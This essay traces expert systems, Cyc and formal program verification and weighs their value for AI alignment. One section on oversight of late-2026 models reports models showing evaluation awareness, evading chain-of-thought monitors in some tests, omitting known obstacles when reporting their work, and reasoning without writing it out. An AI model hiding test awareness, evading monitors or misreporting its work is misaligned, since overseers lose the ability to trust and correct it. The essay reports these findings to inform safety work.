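# AI research lines sidelined by scaling, and what they may still offer alignment

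## What scaling replaced, and how to tell a sidelined idea from a refuted one

From the 1960s to the 1980s, most artificial intelligence (AI) researchers wrote facts, rules and goals in a formal notation and built programs that drew conclusions from them. According to *Between the Booms*, a column on the history of computing in Communications of the ACM, the dominant approaches of those decades owed nothing to statistics. Developers of today's leading systems instead write down very little about the world and rely on a general learning program to extract knowledge from enormous amounts of data.

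The change left several research lines with fewer people and less money. They include expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as rules, and planning programs, which search for actions that lead to a stated goal. They also include work on proving software correct, translating sentences into executable logic, and modelling causes instead of correlations. All of this work bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because it kept knowledge, goals or guarantees in a form people could inspect. How useful the work is now depends partly on why researchers turned away from it.

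### Learned weights and written symbols

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, a node or "neuron", takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the output might be max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where the weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b are adjustable. Nodes form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine of the late 1950s, had a 400-pixel camera, one layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. The largest current models have trillions of weights.

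A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next piece of text from what came before. To write an answer, it predicts one piece, appends it and predicts again. This kind of prediction predates these networks. In the 1970s, a speech-recognition group at IBM began using the probability that one English word follows another to guess what a speaker had said. Its richest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed for its defense in antitrust cases. A modern model uses thousands of preceding words, and developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

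Scaling means improving AI mainly by training larger neural networks on more data with more computation. Its best-known defence is a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* recounts his argument that learning and search, given ever more computing power, keep beating systems hand-built from human insight.

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote. The weights have "no documented correspondence to specific pieces of knowledge", according to Communications of the ACM. The network's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs, are no easier to read. Researchers kept finding single neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition,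 the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same one for unrelated concepts. In 2023 an automated project at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata disputes that picture in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the famous examples were misread and that better tools make most neurons legible. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact shares depend on what counts as a single job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. If this holds up, the parts of a network are far more readable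 than most of the field believed, but the harder task of explaining an answer produced by many thousands of those parts acting together would remain.

In a symbolic system, by contrast, the parts are already statements. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense, contains entries saying that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. An inference program concludes from these that seeing your daughter would make you smile, and anyone who doubts the conclusion can check the three entries to find the faulty one. The weakness of this approach is that some people do not love their children, and every such exception requires another entry, of which Cyc now has more than 25 million.

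### Three properties that come apart

People who value explicit symbols often praise them as "transparent", which can mean at least three different things. A small invented program helps show the differences. It sets the dose on a drug pump by two rules: a patient under 40 kg gets 2 mg per kilogram, and a patient of 40 kg or more gets 80 mg.

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can find out why a system produced an output. When a nurse asks why a 30 kg child gets 60 mg, the system's rule for patients under 40 kg fully explains the dose.

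*Verifiability* is the degree to which someone can prove or mechanically check a stated property of a system. For example, suppose a rule sets the dose at 2w mg when the weight w is below 40, and at 80 mg otherwise. The dose never exceeds 80 mg, because 2w is below 80 whenever w is below 40, and the dose is otherwise exactly 80. This proof covers every possible weight, which no number of trial runs could do.

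*Oversight* is people's ability to notice, judge and correct what a system does. The nurse sees 60 mg on the display, knows that this child's kidneys are failing, and turns the dose down. This requires a display, medical training and a control that works in time, but no knowledge of the rules.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a doctor adds a third rule that doubles the next dose after a missed one. The rule base is still readable, but a 35 kg child who has missed a dose now gets 140 mg, which exceeds the limit. Reading the rules one at a time would not reveal the fault, because it comes from their combination. Real rule bases have hundreds or thousands of rules, so a person may be able to explain any single output and still not know whether a dangerous one is possible.

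The reverse also happens. If the dose depended on thirty yes-or-no facts about the patient, there would be 2³⁰ combinations, or just over a billion. A computer could write a separate argument for each one, and a proof checker (a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules) could accept them all. The limit would be as certain as in the two-rule case, but nobody would read the proof or learn from it why the limit holds.

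A proof also shows only that a program, plan or system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. A pump that always delivers 0 mg satisfies "never more than 80 mg". The original program also satisfies it when someone enters a 30 kg child's weight in pounds. The program reads the weight as 66 kg, applies the adult rule and delivers 80 mg, which is a third too much, but the proof is still valid. Engineers use the term trusted base for everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people think it means. Here it includes the proof checker, the pump's hardware and the person typing in the weight.

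Tests also depend on a specification, usually a less explicit one. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score for comparing methods, measures agreement with the answers its makers marked as correct. A requirement such as "do not mislead the user" has no formula like the one for the pump, so testers write scenarios and grading instructions as a stand-in. A proof covers every case its specification describes, but this is an advantage only if the specification is right.

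### What oversight of leading models rests on in late 2026

Leading developers base their published safety assessments on observation, much of it from behavioural tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's September model to describe its abilities and risks, covers whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it avoids a forbidden shortcut planted by testers, and how honestly it deals with a user when its search tool is broken. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a research organisation, ran their own evaluations.

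Developers also monitor models as they work. Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a second program can search this text for signs of sabotage or deceit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes both these after-the-fact checks and measures that block actions outright, such as confining a model to an isolated computing environment.

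Partial interpretability is another source of evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in writing and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. The training does not directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. In a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the technique revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not said so in its output.

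Recognition of this kind, which researchers call evaluation awareness, weakens behavioural tests, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. It is getting more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, and more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that monitors which see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, but expects that they will soon be of little value where it matters most.

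A second problem for monitors is that a model may not write down its reasoning, even when it isn't trying to evade them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability researchers have shifted from seeking a full account of how networks work to building tools for present-day safety. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

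Anthropic's report relies on graded judgements, for example that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. The evaluation organisation METR examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the evidence came close to ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their reason is still uncomfortable, because an assurance based on limited ability weakens as models become more capable.

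### Sidelined, refuted or never abandoned

Gaps like these make older methods that came with proofs and readable rules appealing again. Those methods may have already been tried and failed, but we need to check the history of each research line separately to find out.

A claim is *refuted* if it has failed a fair test of what its proponents said it would deliver. A research line is *sidelined* if it lost researchers, funding or attention without anyone showing its central claims to be false. To tell which happened, one has to establish what the line's proponents claimed, and then whether anyone tested that claim and found it false. Lines often lost support because of comparisons that measured something else, such as accuracy on a benchmark, coverage of unusual cases, or cost. Losing on cost is a real loss, and it counts as a refutation if low cost was part of the claim. Unlike a mathematical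 disproof, though, it may not be permanent, because a method that was too expensive in 1990 may be affordable now.

The history of neural networks shows why the distinction matters. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. The textbook example of a pattern it can't recognise is "exactly one of two inputs is on". Suppose a single node outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. To recognise the pattern, it must output 1 when either input is on alone, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and 0 when both are off, so b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The node then also outputs 1 when both inputs are on, so no choice of weights works.

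This refuted the hope that one layer would be enough. Networks with more layers escape the limitation, but nobody yet had a well-established way to train them. Computer scientists dropped them anyway, and by the 1980s their AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks of any kind. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented a training method that began a revival, but neural networks took another quarter of a century to become central to the field. They were sidelined for most of that time, but their absence from the textbooks did not mean that neural networks in general had been refuted.

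Part of the case for a research line can fail while the rest survives. Researchers on language long held that a machine could not process English without knowledge of the world. They pointed to pairs such as "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", where only someone who knows that there are fruit flies but no time flies can tell which word is the verb. They concluded that people would have to write such knowledge down. IBM's speech group went ahead without doing so, and by 1984 it had a system that reliably transcribed words from a vocabulary of five thousand, although a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. Usable speech recognition therefore did not have to wait for hand-encoded knowledge. IBM's success had no bearing on a separate claim, that a system with written knowledge can justify its conclusions step by step.

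Expert opinion is no substitute for such a test. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, the vast majority said no, and most thought substantial use of symbolic methods would be necessary. Sutton, asked the same year, called adding hand-crafted symbols "probably a mistake". These are forecasts about which methods will work best, and a symbolic method that performs far worse than the best system could still be the better way to check what that system does.

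Another possible outcome is that people never stopped using the idea. When the market for expert systems collapsed at the end of the 1980s, companies no longer gained anything by calling their software AI. Many went on encoding rules to automate complicated procedures, and in the 1990s they sold the same basic idea as "business logic". Rules also became central to network security, though an AI researcher counting conference papers would have thought work on them had stopped.

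## Expert systems and hand-written knowledge, 1965–2000

Expert systems keep a specialist's written rules separate from the general code that applies them. This research line began in 1965, when researchers at Stanford University started work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Much of DENDRAL's knowledge was still written into ordinary program code. In the 1970s researchers on another Stanford project tried to put all of a program's expertise into rules. They chose a task that doctors often got wrong, prescribing antibiotics. Their program, MYCIN, advised on blood infections and meningitis, and grew from 200 rules in its original version to almost 500 by 1978.

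### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Rule 37 concerns an organism grown from a patient's sample. If the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and did not infect the patient in hospital, there is strong evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain). A medical expert chose the factor for each rule.

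*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) sets out the arithmetic. A set of conditions takes the certainty factor of its least certain member. Suppose three of Rule 37's conditions are certain and the one about oxygen has a factor of 0.8. The conditions together get 0.8, and multiplying by the rule's own factor of 0.8 gives the conclusion 0.64. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5, the total becomes 0.64 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.82. Each new piece of supporting evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1. Any condition with a factor of 0.2 or less counts as unmet, which saves the doctor from answering questions about remote possibilities.

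MYCIN worked backwards from its goal, a method called backward chaining. To recommend a treatment, it needed the organism's identity, so it looked up the rules that draw conclusions about identity. One of these, Rule 3, requires the organism's family. Rule 37 can supply the family, but it requires information about where the patient caught the infection. No rule could provide that, so MYCIN prompted the doctor for it.

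Instead of answering, the doctor could type "why". In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), the program responds with Rule 37, marking three of its conditions as established and the fourth as still open. A second "why" brings up Rule 3, which explains why the program needs the family. The doctor could also type "how" to find out where an established condition came from. For the oxygen condition, the program cites Rule 27 and its factor of 0.8. For the stain, it cites the doctor's answer to question 11.

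These answers came from a record of the rules the program had run. A language model's chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

### The comparison with specialists

MYCIN's developers claimed that rules of this kind were enough for expert-level advice. An early evaluation was hard to interpret, partly because it was unblinded. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore hid the source of each prescription.

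A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case. The treatment the patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. They rated a prescription acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

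| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 each (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

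MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best specialist, and there were only ten cases. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. For one patient, MYCIN and four evaluators prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four evaluators rejected that choice because they wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. The result is good evidence that MYCIN matched specialists on hard cases, but only weak evidence that it surpassed them. MYCIN did this without prescribing large numbers of drugs. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every organism, but in six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

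### Why doctors never used it

MYCIN's developers intended to test the program on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. They give their reasons in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which other computers in the same building could have answered. Doctors could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it. MYCIN ran only on expensive research computers, and it covered too few infections to justify the cost. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product, and after three years only the AI side of the project still had support.

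MYCIN's developers had assumed that a program that performed well on an important problem would spread by itself, which they later called naive. Even a perfect diagnostic program might have saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is a small part of their job, as Senator (2026) points out in *Implications for AI Research*, a comparison of the expert-systems boom with the present one. MYCIN passed the test of its central claim, and its failure as a product doesn't count against the quality of its advice.

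### What it cost to write rules and keep them current

XCON, by contrast, succeeded as a product. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, let customers choose among so many components that most systems it sold were one of a kind. Its technical editors had to check each order for incompatible parts, and DEC had failed to automate the job with conventional programs. John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, built XCON as a rule-based program that worked forwards from the customer's requirements to a full specification. DEC received the first version, which had about 750 rules, in 1980. According to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

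*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON's rule base grew to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC created a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it. DEC evidently thought the rules were worth maintaining, but XCON saved it $25 million a year, and few firms had an application that saved them as much.

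Rules are hard to maintain because they affect one another, as in the drug-pump example. In MYCIN, two rules that each support *Streptococcus* with a certainty factor of 0.1 give a combined factor of 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. This is below the cut-off of 0.2, so without other evidence the program would leave *Streptococcus* off its list of possible causes. Someone setting either number therefore had to know about the other rule.

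Researchers called the difficulty of getting knowledge out of specialists the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Experts seldom had their knowledge ready as rules, so a "knowledge engineer" drafted rules with them, ran the program on cases, showed them the conclusions that looked wrong, and revised. MYCIN's developers tried giving experts tools to edit the rules without an engineer, but judged that these would suffice only in very simple fields. They also considered having a program read medical journals, but concluded that simplifying the articles for it would take as much thought as writing the rules. When specialists used different concepts, the best remedy they found was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

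The bottleneck also shaped the market. By Senator's account, companies were investing roughly $1 billion a year in expert systems around 1985. Some vendors sold "shells", which contained the reasoning code but no rules. They found that this was not a viable business, because customers wanted systems already filled with knowledge of their field, and acquiring that knowledge was the main expense. Buyers also learned that the systems became unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered and could not learn as the world changed.

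### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

The AI pioneer John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a fetus. The program accepted this because it lacked the general knowledge needed to detect the mistake, and no list of medical rules could cover every absurdity of this kind.

Doug Lenat's Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to supply such knowledge, written in formal logic so that programs in many fields could share it. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough by hand, Cyc would be able to learn much of the rest by reading. After four decades and millions of entries, Cyc has some commercial uses, but it has never been able to take over the work from the people writing its entries.

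In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Cyc mainly as a route to trustworthy AI. They argued that Cyc, unlike language models, can show every step behind a conclusion and the source of each piece of knowledge, and they proposed combining the two. Critics such as the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos regard Cyc as a failure because it always needed more entries and could not develop by itself. The two assessments are compatible because the criticism concerns how Cyc acquires knowledge, while Lenat and Marcus were defending how it reasons.

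The critics have the better case on acquisition. Lenat claimed that people could feasibly write enough entries, and a project that pursued this for forty years comes close to a fair test of that claim, though it does not prove that no quantity would ever be enough. Developers of language models obtained much broader coverage from text that people had written for other purposes, though Senator notes that nobody has vetted this knowledge. The evidence against Cyc also concerns only rules that people write, and language models can now write them too.

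### A readable trace that left out the reasons

The defence of Cyc assumes that a visible chain of reasoning is a good explanation. William Clancey had tested a similar assumption on MYCIN by building GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), he recalls being surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

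MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth. When a user asked "why", it could only display the rule and the goal the rule served. This hardly matters for a routine prescription, but if a child had a deadly infection that only tetracycline could treat, a doctor would need to know that the rule exists to prevent stained teeth.

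The rules also hid the strategy behind a diagnosis. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before it considered whether the cause was bacterial, because a rule's author had put the conditions in that order. The author presumably had a medical reason, but the program did not include it. In other cases the order meant nothing, because MYCIN tried competing rules in the order people had entered them. A student could not tell whether one question came before another for a medical reason or by chance. Individual conditions could also mislead. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism, and nothing in the rule showed that this was a social assumption rather than a medical finding.

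When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively, so the missing reasons were not simply an oversight. Replacing the rules with the underlying theory was also impractical, because programs that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for real applications, according to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986).

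Clancey's remedy was to store the reasons alongside the rules. He wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. The explanation for a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis was that alcoholic patients have weaker defences and may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the throat into the lungs. Clancey could supply the missing explanations only by writing still more knowledge by hand.

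Clancey's criticism does not refute the claim that people can inspect explicit rules and correct them one at a time. When MYCIN gave bad advice, an expert could ask "how", trace the answers back to the faulty rule and rewrite it, and the program would use the new version immediately. The later history of expert systems did not show this to be false, and a neural network has no comparable place to make a single correction. However, XCON's maintenance problems show that correcting one rule is much easier than predicting how the correction will affect thousands of others. MYCIN's developers could check a knowledge base for gaps and overlaps, but found that running it on cases was still the best test. They said they could not prove MYCIN's conclusions correct, because rules of thumb are not guaranteed to be right.

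## Proving software correct by hand, 1967–2016

Most programs are easier to reason about than MYCIN's rules of thumb because each instruction has an exact effect. In principle, a person can work out from a program's text what it will do on every input, and prove that this matches a specification. This is called program verification. *How can we reason about software* (Leroy, 2021) traces it to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969.

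### A proof about a loop

In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) drew a program as a flowchart and attached a statement about the program's variables to each arrow. He then checked each command separately to show that if the statement on the arrow into it is true, the statement on the arrow out must be true. If every command passes, each statement is true whenever the program reaches it.

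Hoare adapted the idea to program text. In the notation that grew out of his paper, {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. A loop may repeat any number of times, so proofs about loops use a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. The invariant is therefore still true when the loop ends.

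This program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The precondition is that n is a non-negative whole number. The postcondition is s = n(n+1)/2, the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. The invariant is that s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n.

- **Start.** Both s and i are 0, and 0 = 0 × 1/2. The precondition gives 0 ≤ n.
- **Each pass.** Suppose the invariant holds and i < n. The pass raises i to i + 1, which is at most n, and adds this new value to s. The total becomes i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i.
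- **End.** The loop stops only when i < n is false. Since i ≤ n, i must equal n, so s = n(n+1)/2.

We must still show that the loop stops. Floyd's method is to find a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Here that quantity is n − i, which drops by 1 on each pass and never goes below 0.

This short argument covers infinitely many values of n, but it assumes s can be as large as necessary. Many programs store a number like s in 32 bits, which limits it to 2,147,483,647. The sum passes that limit at n = 65,536, and the program can then give a wrong answer. A proof about the 32-bit version would need n ≤ 65,535 in its precondition.

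### Finding proofs and checking them

A proof about thousands of lines of code is too long to write on paper without mistakes, so researchers built software to help.

In interactive proof, a person guides a program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Coq. The person supplies the invariants and the main steps, and the assistant fills in routine steps and rejects any step that does not follow. This method works for any property that people can state precisely and find a proof for, even over infinitely many inputs, but it takes a great deal of work.

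In model checking, a program automatically explores every state that a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. It could check the loop above for every n up to 1,000, but a search through individual states can never cover all n. The number of states also multiplies with each added component, so ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) reports a check of 1.2 trillion states that took 64 sixteen-core machines five hours. Engineers therefore tend to use model checking for simplified designs or particular properties, and seldom for a program's full behaviour.

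An automatic solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. To prove a claim, a user asks the solver for values that would make the claim false, and the claim holds if the solver establishes that there are none. A solver could handle the algebra in the loop proof, but someone would normally have to supply the invariant, and the solver may never finish on hard formulas. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that solvers improved quickly. On the same machine, the best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 competition problems, and the best of 2011 needed about 40 seconds. Researchers have since used solvers to verify simple systems automatically, according to Heiser's lecture slides, *Verification and seL4* (2021).

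All this software can have bugs of its own. Proof assistants reduce the danger by separating finding a proof, which is hard, from checking it, which is easy. Confirming a step, such as concluding "B" from "A" and "if A then B", takes so little code that people can examine the whole proof checker closely. Users don't have to trust whoever or whatever found the proof, because the checker rejects a wrong step whether it comes from an expert, a buggy search program or, as is now common, an AI system. As *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out, they still have to trust the checker and the specification.

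### The objection that nobody reads the proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, whom Floyd had credited as a source of his ideas, argued that verification was bound to fail. Mathematicians, they said, come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. This process eventually catches most mistakes, though a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem survived for eleven years after its publication in 1879. Proofs about programs, they argued, are long and dull, so nobody would read them, and people could only believe them blindly.

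They also argued that a program's requirements begin as informal wishes, and that no formal method can show that a specification captures them. Real specifications, they said, are long and keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Changing a single line can also alter a program's behaviour completely, so they saw no reason to think an old proof would help with the new version. Nobody had yet verified a working system, and they didn't expect anyone to.

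The paper cost the field funding and put students off entering it, according to a report of a later debate on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, thought the paper compared sensible engineering with only the most naive view of verification, though he conceded that quite a few people held that view.

Machine checking largely answers the argument about readers, because people need to read the specification and the checker but not the proof. Everyone who uses a proof assistant relies on the same checker, so it gets the repeated scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues valued in mathematics. They had dismissed faith in automatic verifiers as blind, but they were criticizing the idea of a machine that would also find the proofs. Machine checking does not answer their point about informal wishes.

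### The objection that a proof is not about a machine

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical argument in *Program verification* (1988). He wrote that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, and people can learn how a physical process will behave only by observation. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory.

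In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 review of the dispute, Barwise accepted the distinction but not Fetzer's pessimism. Every use of mathematics in science or engineering concerns a model, and its conclusions are only as good as how well the model matches the world. Computers match their models unusually well because people designed them to. Barwise worried more about a program's surroundings. An air-traffic system can compute exactly what its designers intended and still fail because they did not anticipate a situation or a user.

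In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks that proof makes testing unnecessary. Paulson created Isabelle and is hardly neutral, but he is right that testing has a serious weakness of its own. He compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Similarly, someone could test the 32-bit version of the adding program on every n up to 65,535 and find nothing wrong.

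### An operating-system kernel with a complete proof

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presented a proof about a working microkernel, despite the prediction that nobody would verify a working system. A microkernel is the core of an operating system. It controls access to memory and keeps programs apart, so a fault in it can compromise everything that runs on top. The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and it ran nearly as fast as comparable kernels without proofs.

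"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" (2009) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to connect three descriptions of the seL4 kernel. An abstract specification states what each operation does, a more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third description is the C code itself. The paper proves that the detailed specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the detailed one can do. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no malicious request can overrun its memory.

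The proof ran to 200,000 lines. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in it. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple mistakes such as typos, but in many cases they could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the kernel's binary code matches the C, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct. The developers still test seL4. According to Paulson, they check its timing, the code that the proof assumes is correct, and whether the specified behaviour is what they intended.

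### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and a bug in the compiler can make a correct program misbehave. Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, and used Coq to prove that its output behaves as the original program requires. The code and proof together came to 42,000 lines.

In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. Fisher and colleagues report that the study found 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part that Leroy had not verified and in its description of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the testers had found none in its verified middle stages, which rearrange and optimise the program. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages.

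This comes close to a fair test of whether verification prevents bugs. The testers had no stake in CompCert, they used the same method on all the compilers, and the bugs they found in CompCert were in the parts that the proof didn't cover. CompCert did trade some speed for reliability, as its compiled code ran 12% slower than that of GCC, the standard compiler, at a common optimisation setting.

### Attacks on verified aircraft

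From 2012 to 2017, the US military research agency DARPA tried the same methods on whole vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It hired a red team of professional attackers, led by Draper Laboratory, and gave the team the vehicles' source code and documentation. In the first trial, the team took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

HACMS researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software. They wrote many parts in a new language that rules out a large class of memory errors, and proved that the aircraft would ignore any message that lacked valid credentials. The attackers got six more weeks and failed to break in. This trial doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs, because the original quadcopter had almost no security and almost any competent redesign would have helped.

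In a later, more demanding trial, the researchers used seL4 to divide the onboard computer into two compartments, one for critical software and one for an unverified camera application running on Linux. They gave the attackers full control of the Linux compartment. The attackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of their compartment or disturb the flight. They also failed to do either on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

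Fisher and colleagues, who managed HACMS, describe it enthusiastically. Draper Laboratory agrees that the vehicles were secure to an unprecedented degree against many important kinds of attack, but found that vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, and a ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because its braking was poorly modeled. In both cases, the specification did not match what people wanted. Other weaknesses were in communications, which DARPA had largely excluded, and in the work of non-experts who thought the tools guaranteed more than they did. Barwise had expected this kind of failure.

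### Why few programs have proofs

Verification never competed with machine learning on a shared benchmark. As Fetzer argued, it could never provide certainty about a physical computer. The more modest claim, that verified code meets its specification if the stated assumptions hold, has survived demanding tests, but the cost of verification limited it to a few uses.

Writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar kernel correct would take only 6. They also cited a rule of thumb that the highest levels of conventional security certification cost $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for a kernel of this size. Proof can therefore make sense where customers already pay for such assurance, but most software has no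 such customers.

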